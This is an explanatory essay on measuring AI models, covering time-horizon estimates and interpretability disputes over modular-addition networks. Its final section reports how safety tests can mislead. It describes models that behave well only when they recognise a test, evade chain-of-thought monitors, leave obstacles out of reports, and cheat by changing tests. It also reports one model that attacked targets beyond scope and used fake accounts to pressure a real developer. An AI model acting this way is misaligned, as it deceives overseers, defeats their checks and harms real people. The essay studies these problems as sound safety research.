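Repeated runs of each task can show whether tasks of equal length differ in difficulty for a model, just as they distinguished the two models that both averaged 60 correct answers. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. If task length alone determined a model's chance of success, its repeated runs on a task should have all succeeded or all failed in about 60 percent of cases, but they did so in 83 percent. Much of the apparent chance in the average curve is therefore a stable difference between tasks that a given model can do and tasks that it can't.

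Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of all the models. Difficulty rose with length over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a single failure rate per minute, under which a model that solved 90 percent of two-minute tasks would solve only 21 percent of 30-minute ones. Either length is a poor measure of difficulty in this range, or METR's 30-minute tasks are easier per minute than its shorter ones. In the second case, the mix of tasks changes with length, contrary to the assumption in the table's example.

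If the mix does stay the same, repeated runs can also indicate whether failure rates rise or fall within tasks. In the table, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed with probability 0.477, which is also the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task. These match because, with a constant failure rate, two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run, whatever the rate is. If instead all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the failure rate within each task fell from 0.45 to 0.29, the average curve would be the same, but two runs of a one-hour task would both succeed with probability 0.636², or 0.405. In general, Zhao shows that the chance of two successes matches the chance of one success on a task more than twice as long if the rate falls, and less than twice as long if it rises.

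By the same reasoning, if rates are constant, the length at which all four runs succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary time horizon. Zhao cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that this length was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon in METR's data. That points towards rising rates, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord had concluded.

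Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. In the first data release, the five models with the longest horizons all showed rising rates, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. (Runs started together might fail together for reasons such as a server fault, which would look like a difference between tasks.) In the second release, nine of ten such models showed rising rates when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human completion times. METR estimated the times for the rest. Little of the evidence for a falling rate therefore remains, though the evidence against one is weak.

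### The same first steps in a longer task

Even a reliable finding that failure rates rise would have two possible explanations. An agent might become more likely to fail as it works, for example because its mistakes accumulate, or long tasks might be harder per minute from the start. If success falls with task length, results recorded only at the end of each task can't distinguish the two, because a single curve of progress through a task can always be drawn to match those results. Inferring the first explanation requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

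Zhao tested this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. The prompt gave a starting number and two lists, and at each step the model had to multiply the previous result by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. Each problem had a 48-step version and a 24-step version that was identical to its first half. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed.

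The drop recurred in three more experiments, each with new problems. In one, a second open model, gpt-oss-20b, was 31.5 percentage points less likely to get the first 48 steps right when the task had 96 steps. The prefix assumption therefore fails on this task for both models. It may still hold for METR's tasks, which involve software work rather than chains of arithmetic, but nobody can check that from final results alone.

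Because every step has a known answer, Zhao could also measure the failure rate within a run. If that rate is constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right must be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, it was about 50 percentage points below that square on average, so for at least some problems, failures accumulated faster in the second half. This comparison doesn't need the prefix assumption, because both numbers come from the same runs.

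The later steps were not inherently harder. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate returned to that of a short task. In another experiment, Zhao lengthened the lists in the prompt but still asked for only 24 results. The longer lists accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b, although they added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to Qwen3-8B's prompt.

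Ord's account of a chain of steps, each with a fixed risk of failure, is unlikely to hold for this task given these results, because the risk at a step depends on what else is in the prompt. The results don't show why the model fails at a particular step. It may pick the wrong entry from a longer list, or lose its place in its own reasoning, which also grew longer when the lists did. Zhao sorted the errors by type, but this didn't settle the question.

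For METR's tasks, even less is known about individual failures. A constant rate of failed attempts could come from rare mistakes that the agent never repairs, or from frequent mistakes that it usually repairs. Transcripts can help distinguish these. METR's 2025 paper compared failed runs of older and newer models and found the newer ones markedly better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating a failed action. A success curve can't show that difference, because it counts a successful run with ten repaired mistakes the same as one with no mistakes.

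## Two proposed algorithms for modular addition

Researchers can read every number a neural network computes, so they can learn much more about how it works than they could from a transcript. Networks that do simple arithmetic are a good test of whether this access is enough to identify the mechanism, because mathematicians fully understand the task and the networks are small enough to analyse in detail.

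Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 59, the numbers run from 0 to 58 and then start again, so 40 + 30 is 11 (70 − 59). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on this task and compared two of them closely. Both networks get all 3,481 possible sums right, so accuracy can't distinguish them.

### One sum, two procedures

A network represents each number by a list of learned values called an embedding. In both networks, the embeddings place the 59 numbers around a circle. In the simplest arrangement, consecutive numbers are 360/59, or about 6.1, degrees apart, so 40 is at 244.1 degrees and 30 is at 183.1.

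The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described in similar networks, adds the two angles. The total is 427.1 degrees, a full turn plus 67.1 degrees, and the number at 67.1 degrees is 11. A network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it would have to use identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

This requires multiplying a value from one input by a value from the other. A network can do so with attention, the component that sets how much weight each input gets based on the inputs themselves.

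The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 40 and 30, the midpoint lies 0.86 of the way from the centre to the edge, at an angle of 213.6 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 427.1 degrees, which is the same direction as 67.1 degrees, so the answer is again 11. The numbers 5 and 6 also add up to 11. Their midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 33.6 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 67.1 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

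This procedure needs no multiplication of one input by the other. The network adds coordinates and takes absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| roughly follows cos 2*t*. Ordinary network layers can easily compute absolute values. (The real network combines more terms than this.)

To answer, a network gives every candidate *c* a score and picks the highest. Let *w* = 2π*k*/59, where *k* is the number of positions between consecutive numbers on the circle. Then

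Clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both scores are highest at the correct answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on the difference between the two inputs. The table gives the correct answer's score when *k* is 1.

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
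|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 6 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 + 30 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 35 + 5 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The numbers 35 and 5 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One of the three main circles in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network has a *k* of 17. On that circle, 35 and 5 are only 21 positions apart, and the Pizza score rises to 0.44.

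### How the two networks differed

One of the two networks has ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues fixed the other network's attention weights, which removes the easy way to multiply. They concluded that the first network runs the Clock algorithm and the second runs the Pizza algorithm.

They based this partly on a measure called gradient symmetricity, which compares how an output score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so both responses are the same. In the Clock algorithm, the response to a change in one embedding depends on the other. The average similarity of the responses was 99.37 percent in the Pizza network and 33.36 percent in the Clock network.

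A second measure, distance irrelevance, takes the score of the correct answer for every sum and calculates

average spread among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b* / spread among all pairs

where spread means standard deviation. If the score depends only on the difference, as in the Pizza formula, the result is 0. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. (A perfect Clock would give every correct answer the same score, leaving no spread to measure. The real network's scores vary with *a* + *b*, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to an imperfect last step.)

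Distance irrelevance uses only the networks' output scores. These scores can distinguish two networks that choose the same answers, without anyone examining their internals. More detailed behavioural data helped distinguish the networks here, just as repeated runs helped distinguish models with equal averages.

Zhong and colleagues also checked how well each formula fitted the Pizza network's scores when they kept one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 percent. The Clock formula would fit even a pure Pizza network fairly well because the two formulas overlap, so the 75 percent is not necessarily partial support for the Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from each formula and found that the other one explained 81 percent of their variance. The overlap follows from the extra factor |cos|,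 whose average is 2/π and whose average square is 1/2, since (2/π)²/(1/2) is about 0.81.

A better test is how much more variance the two formulas explain together than one explains alone. Adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula raised the explained variance by 0.19 for artificial Pizza scores. For the networks that *Grokking Can Be Steered* trained to add modulo 31, the increase was at most 0.0012, about the same as for noise.

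Keeping only one circle is also an intervention. It reduced the Pizza network's accuracy to 32.8 percent overall and to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as expected if midpoints near the centre give too weak a signal. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on this difference. These results are stronger evidence than a good fit, because the Pizza algorithm predicts a pattern of mistakes that the intact network never makes.

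Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks whose attention ranged from fixed to fully adjustable. As attention became more adjustable, the networks switched sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like values, and wider networks switched at a higher level of adjustability. But only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones. The rest appeared to use lines or more complicated curves.

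### One strategy for all the networks

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) traced the odd curves to the choice of axes, because each plot combined coordinates from two circles with different values of *k*. They argue that all these networks, and simpler ones without attention, follow a single strategy related to the Chinese remainder theorem.

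That theorem lets someone replace one large modular sum with several small ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine the answer to a sum modulo 91. If they are 3 and 10, the answer is 10. The theorem offers no such shortcut for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group of nearby candidates, and only the correct answer is in every group.

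For example, the three main circles of the Pizza network have *k* equal to 17, 3 and 44. Suppose the correct answer is 11 and each circle contributes a Clock score. On each circle, 11 scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.994. The neighbours are 4 and 18 on the first circle, 31 and 50 on the second, and 7 and 15 on the third. When the network adds the three scores, 11 gets a total of 3, and the next-highest total is 1.94, for 31 and 50.

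McCracken and colleagues estimated how many randomly chosen circles are needed for a clear lead, and found that the number grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For one choice of required lead and a 50% chance of achieving it, the number is ln *n*, or about 4 for a modulus of 59 and 8 for 4,013. The number of circles in trained networks also closely followed a logarithmic curve.

To test the strategy, they fitted simple waves to the neurons' responses and replaced the neurons with the fitted waves. The networks still got every sum right under a wide range of training settings. In networks with attention, the layers after the first also needed waves that depend directly on *a* + *b*.

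McCracken and colleagues treated Clock and Pizza as two implementations of their abstract algorithm, which they compared to a general search method that programmers can implement in several ways. They left open the possibility that Clock and Pizza networks differ in detail.

### The same disc in both networks

That December, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* and disputed that the two implementations were distinct. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the inputs to neurons that use the same circle, and the points for all 3,481 sums formed a disc.

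A disc is what the Pizza algorithm predicts, because midpoints fill the inside of the circle. If attention had already added the angles, as the Clock algorithm requires, the points would lie on the circle itself. The form of the neurons explains the disc. Let *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ be the angles of the two inputs. A typical neuron receives a wave in each of them, and if both waves have the same shift *φ*, then

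cos(*θ*ₐ + *φ*) + cos(*θ*ᵦ + *φ*) = (cos *θ*ₐ + cos *θ*ᵦ) cos *φ* − (sin *θ*ₐ + sin *θ*ᵦ) sin *φ*

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint. The output of such a neuron depends on the inputs only through that midpoint, whatever the value of *φ*. In hundreds of newly trained networks, with fixed or adjustable attention, the two shifts were usually equal or nearly equal.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks without attention that receive the two embeddings side by side. In these networks, the two shifts varied independently, and the first layer's inputs formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which here takes four dimensions to describe. Because the disc is a flattened version of this torus, they regard all the designs as variants of one computation. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

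The side-by-side networks have low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, like the Clock network, but they don't add angles before the first layer. These two values can therefore be evidence against the Pizza algorithm without showing that a network uses the Clock, which is a gap in the original argument. Ecologists made the same kind of inference when they took the failure of a neutral model as evidence for niches.

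The two published networks still differ in measurable ways that the shared disc does not explain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the two attention designs across the newly trained networks, using a statistical distance that is 0 for identical distributions. The distance was only 0.03 for where neurons respond most strongly, but 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. The designs overlap on both older measures, so neither measure can classify every network.

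Part of the difference may come from a few neurons in networks with adjustable attention. These neurons also respond to a wave that depends on the sum of the inputs, as they would if attention did a little of the multiplying. A component can account for little of the variation in a layer and still affect the final scores, so the 99 percent figure does not rule out that these neurons matter. Researchers could test this by removing that wave from the Clock network and checking whether its distance irrelevance falls towards the Pizza network's.

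### Counting mechanisms

How many mechanisms there are depends on the level of description.

| Level of description | How the networks group |
|---|---|
| Answers | All add correctly modulo 59 |
| Overall strategy | All combine several circles to single out the answer |
| Input to the first layer of neurons | Mostly a disc with either kind of attention, a torus in the side-by-side networks |
| Effect of *a* − *b* on the scores | Strong in the Pizza network and weak in the Clock network, with many networks in between |
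| Individual weights | Every trained network is different |

These descriptions are compatible, just as a forest can look neutral on a coarse map and not on a fine one. Which one is useful depends on what someone wants to predict. The overall strategy explains why an intact network needs several circles, but it doesn't predict which sums the network will get wrong when only one circle is left, because Pizza and Clock networks fail on different sums. Zhong and colleagues' labels still help with that prediction, even if the Clock label misdescribes the network's first steps.

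### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

The researchers in this dispute compared a few algorithms they had thought of themselves. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* how many explanations of a network would pass the usual tests if someone tried to list them all. They used a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

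One way to explain such a network is to find a part of it, called a circuit, that performs the task on its own, and then interpret each neuron in the circuit as a logical operation. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 536 interpretations consistent with its activity, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

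The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. For example, XOR can be computed from two intermediate results: P, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and Q, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The output is 1 if P and Q are both 1, and 0 otherwise. To test whether certain neurons represent P, a researcher runs the network on one pair of inputs, copies the activity of those neurons into a run on another pair, and checks whether the output changes as it should if they represent P.

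Suppose the researcher copies P from the inputs (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0). P changes from 0 to 1 while Q remains 1, so the output should become 1, although XOR is 0 for both pairs of inputs. This makes the test much more demanding than checking answers. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to neurons that passed every such test, including matches for both algorithms.

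XOR has only four possible input pairs, so there are only 16 combinations to copy between. Repeating this test cannot separate explanations that pass on all 16, even though the researchers could read and change every neuron.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to four operations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

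These totals overstate the number of distinct mechanisms, because they include the same algorithm again whenever it fits a slightly different set of neurons. A circuit that works alone may also contribute little when the whole network is running. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that requires researchers to account for the parts they leave out, for instance by showing that these make no difference. That would probably eliminate many of the circuits, but it is less clear that it would let researchers choose between two algorithms that both pass the copying test.

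Méloux and colleagues also consider whether a unique explanation is necessary. If someone only wants to predict or control a network's behaviour, two explanations that support the same predictions and interventions may be equally useful. The difference between them matters once someone relies on a prediction that only one of them supports.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The copying test depends on a mapping, a rule for translating the network's activity into the steps of an algorithm. In larger networks, a step rarely corresponds to just a few neurons, so researchers train a mapping that can combine many neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves that task.

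The proof makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is with sentences.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions mild, though they note that the second and third can fail in some settings. Much of the argument depends on the second. If every input produces distinct activity in the network, a complicated mapping can recover the input from that activity and calculate the algorithm's steps itself. When a researcher changes a step, the mapping can set the network's activity to values that produce the required output. The match then comes mostly from the mapping, so it reveals very little about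 the network.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used unfinished sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate step records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With flexible mappings, the algorithm matched Pythia language models perfectly even before training, when their weights were random. A test that an untrained model can pass provides no evidence that a trained model uses the algorithm. The neutral model's good fit at Barro Colorado had the same weakness, because simulated forests with strong competition passed that test too.

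Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that one way to make the test informative again is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate the network's activity but not bend it. A flexible mapping gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, even before the 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to solve the task at about 3,000 steps. The match with a linear mapping improved roughly in step with the model's performance. Excluding mappings that could perform the computation themselves makes a proposed algorithm easier to reject, just as fixing a neutral model's immigration rate from outside data makes that model easier to reject.

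Restricting the mappings to linear ones is only a partial solution. Linear mappings miss some of the information that networks store, and nobody has a general rule for how much flexibility to allow. Even a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the mapping had learned part of the task. The restriction matters little in the modular addition networks, because each circle lies in a plane that a linear mapping can pick out.

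The other remedy is to test the mapping on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned mapping would work on other inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names. It worked on new sentences with those names but failed on sentences with different ones. The new inputs therefore have to differ from the training data in a way that exposes memorisation, which is also why evaluators write new benchmark questions.

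Such tests may also be possible in much larger models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which uses a single mechanism to add months, weekdays and hours. The mechanism's interacting parts are circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. If the three kinds of sum do share this mechanism, disturbing one circle should cause related errors in all of them, including in sums that the researchers did not use to find the mechanism. As with the ablated benchmark abilities, the researchers would also have to check that the damage is specific to addition.

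## Clean results on safety tests and the motives behind them

A safety test gives an AI model an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deceiving a supervisor or attacking a computer outside its permitted targets, and records whether the model does it. Developers care about the result mainly as a prediction of how the model will behave in real work. OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a very clean result from one such test. The test gave models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they would exceed its intended scope. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the authorised target, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 percent of cases when it ran without OpenAI's production safeguards.

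At least four explanations could account for a clean result on a safety test, and they predict different behaviour elsewhere. The model may have sound dispositions, meaning that it behaves well for reasons that also apply outside the test. It may behave well only when it recognises a test. It may do whatever it expects its grader, the process that scores its work, to reward. Or it may be unable to do the harmful thing.

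| Why the test result is clean | Real work with no sign of a test | A grader that rewards misconduct | After a large gain in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound dispositions | Good conduct | Good conduct | Good conduct |
| Good conduct only in recognised tests | Possible misconduct | Good conduct if the model recognises a test | Possible misconduct outside tests |
| Pleasing the grader | Hard to predict, with no grader to please | Misconduct | Misconduct where the grader rewards it |
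| Inability | Little harm | Little harm | Possible harm |

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or only represented internally, that it is in a test. It is not a motive, because a model could recognise every test and still behave the same way everywhere. Researchers at OpenAI study a broader category called metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario. They note that metagaming is harmless by itself, but that a model must be capable of it to get around safeguards.

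### A one percent rate with two meanings

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of its tests. It might misbehave at that rate in every situation. Or it might recognise 90 percent of the tests and behave perfectly in those, but misbehave in 10 percent of the rest:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

In real work that neither model misclassifies as a test, the first would misbehave 1 percent of the time and the second 10 percent.

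More generally, let *q* be the share of tests that a model recognises and *u* its rate of misconduct when it doesn't recognise a test. If it always behaves well in recognised tests, then

observed rate = (1 − *q*)*u*

The table shows what *u* would have to be if the tests show a misconduct rate of 1 percent. The last column shows how high *u* could be if 1,000 tests show no misconduct. At that value, a model would have only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record.

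| Share of tests recognised (%) | *u* if tests show 1% misconduct (%) | Upper limit on *u* after 1,000 clean tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 3 |
| 99 | 100 | 30 |

As with the two models that both averaged 60 correct answers, running more tests once each can't distinguish these models, but repeating each test would help a little. If the second model recognises the same tests every time, all its misconduct comes from the other tenth. Two runs of a randomly chosen test would then both show misconduct 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for the first model. But a model may also misbehave mostly on a few tests because they offer a stronger temptation, rather than because it recognises the others.

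Evaluators can instead sort the tests by whether the model recognised them. Among 1,000 tests, they would find no misconduct in the 900 that the second model recognised and about 10 cases in the other 100. Recognition is hard to detect, however. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, in a chain of thought, and sometimes mention there that a task looks like a test. If the second model did so in only half of the tests it recognised, evaluators would class 450 tests as recognised and 550 as unrecognised. They would find misconduct in about 10 of those 550, or 1.8 percent, and so underestimate the true rate of 10 percent in unrecognised tests.

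### Signs of awareness in system cards

Developers report some evidence of silent recognition in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and safety. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises a finding from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Awareness of a grader during training is related to awareness of a safety test, but it is not the same.

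OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The card says that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment results show. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

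OpenAI measures metagaming by what the model writes in its chain of thought. It uses the narrower term "oversight gaming" when the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that makes the test result less meaningful. Both measures miss reasoning that the model doesn't write down, and the card reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the model took a test for real work just because its chain of thought shows no metagaming.

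Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, drew a similar conclusion about its own results for GPT-6 Astra. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo said that because of the higher rates of evaluation awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment. When a model recognises tests, its clean record is less informative, but that doesn't suggest the model misbehaves elsewhere.

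The trend continued with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its chain of thought. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading over time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), he adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, including when it did not say so.

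The formula shows when this argument holds. If a model's misconduct rate in tests stays at 1 percent while the share of tests it recognises rises from 80 to 90 percent, *u* must have doubled from 5 to 10 percent. But this assumes that recognition keeps the rate low. If it doesn't, the rate outside tests could be 1 percent in both cases. Similar scores and rising awareness therefore allow for a higher misconduct rate outside tests, but they don't show that the rate has risen.

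### When different tests disagree

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra on hacking exercises before its release. AISI used language models to simulate the whole environment, so the model's actions could not affect anyone, and switched off the classifiers that normally block unauthorised attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software or services that the target relies on.

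OpenAI and AISI each tested whether models would exceed the scope of a hacking task, but their tests ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. A general disposition to stay within scope can't easily explain both results. OpenAI's training may have made GPT-6 Astra careful in situations that resemble OpenAI's test but not in those that AISI simulated. GPT-6 Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested more often in one test than in the other.

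Recognising a test could also increase misconduct. A model that identifies AISI's environment as a simulation might attack more freely because no real person could be harmed. Correcting for evaluation awareness might therefore mean raising or lowering the measured rate of misconduct, depending on the test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an earlier test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

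These runs show what the model did, but it is less clear why. A clearer boundary around the exercise might have prevented the attack if the model mistook the real developer for part of the simulation, but the problem is more serious if it knew the developer was real. It is also uncertain why some models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Counting incidents can't settle this, because either cause would lower the count.

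### Suppressing the signs of a test

Researchers can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. One method, called steering, measures the average difference between a network's internal activity on prompts that look like tests and its activity on prompts that look like real work. Researchers then shift the activity towards the real-work pattern while the model takes a test. If this fully suppresses recognition, the model in the example that recognises 90 percent of its tests would go from 1 percent misconduct to 10 percent, while the model that behaves the same everywhere would stay at 1 percent. If it only halves the share of tests recognised, the first model's rate would rise to 5.5 percent.

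Højmark and colleagues also summarise a related experiment that Anthropic ran on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic used linear probes, which are simple formulas for reading a property from a network's activity, and found that the model internally distinguished environments that were easier to exploit for reward from harder ones. This distinction grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Steering against the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

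The experiment shows that the representation affects what the model does, which a probe alone could not show. But it measured reward during training, not misconduct in safety tests, and its result is ambiguous in the same way as that of the mussel removal. Reward could have fallen because the steering stopped the model from catering to its grader or because it damaged the model's general abilities.

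A rise in misconduct after steering would need similar care to interpret. Safety tests contain more suspicious requests and ethical conflicts than ordinary tasks do, so the direction that distinguishes tests from real work may also carry information about these. Suppressing it might make the model worse at noticing that an action is wrong. Researchers can steer equally hard in random directions to check whether disturbing the model in any way raises misconduct. If misconduct rises from 1 to 10 percent with the test-related direction but also to 6 percent with random ones, most of the rise comes from disturbing the model. They can also test whether the steered model still does ordinary tasks well and recognises obvious wrongdoing.

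If misconduct doesn't rise when steering is used to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, the model may have sound dispositions, or the steering may have failed to suppress that recognition. A network can represent the same fact in several places, so finding one direction that matches a concept doesn't rule out other representations of it, as the dispute over networks that do modular addition suggests.

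### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Suppose one model does what its developer intends and another does what its grader rewards. They behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, which is most of the time in training. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart. They call the second model's tendency reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader's preferences, where a belief is information the model acts on as if it were true.

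Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would be simplest, but models may disbelieve the statement or recognise the set-up as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried it, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. They therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos, which a language model had written to describe an imaginary world as fact. In one document, OpenAI's leadership calls double quotation marks in code a commitment to its values.

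Most of the experiments used harmless choices of coding style. In the programming language Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. In their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they define

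grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows users, and 0 for one that ignores both.

The test needs two authorities whose preferences conflict. In early trials, each copy learned the preference of only one authority, and the models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority it was. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that a fictional European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learned only the grader's preference could infer that users share it, and follow it to help them. The documents also never described how AI models behave, because the model might then have imitated the description.

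To check that the measurement works, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it had learned to please. But on three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the researchers think their extra training had not fully overcome this tendency.

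A second check used models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, in which they learned to cheat by changing the tests. This training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. This check is more convincing than the first because Højmark and colleagues had not made the cheating models, and the documents never mentioned the methods of cheating.

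### Four stages of one training run

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at four stages of its reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These versions had not received safety training. For each stage, they made 36 copies to cover three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions of conflict, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

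On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest stage to the latest, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional European law. The gaps for pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a test of broken promises, but results were mixed on two of the other main sets of tasks.

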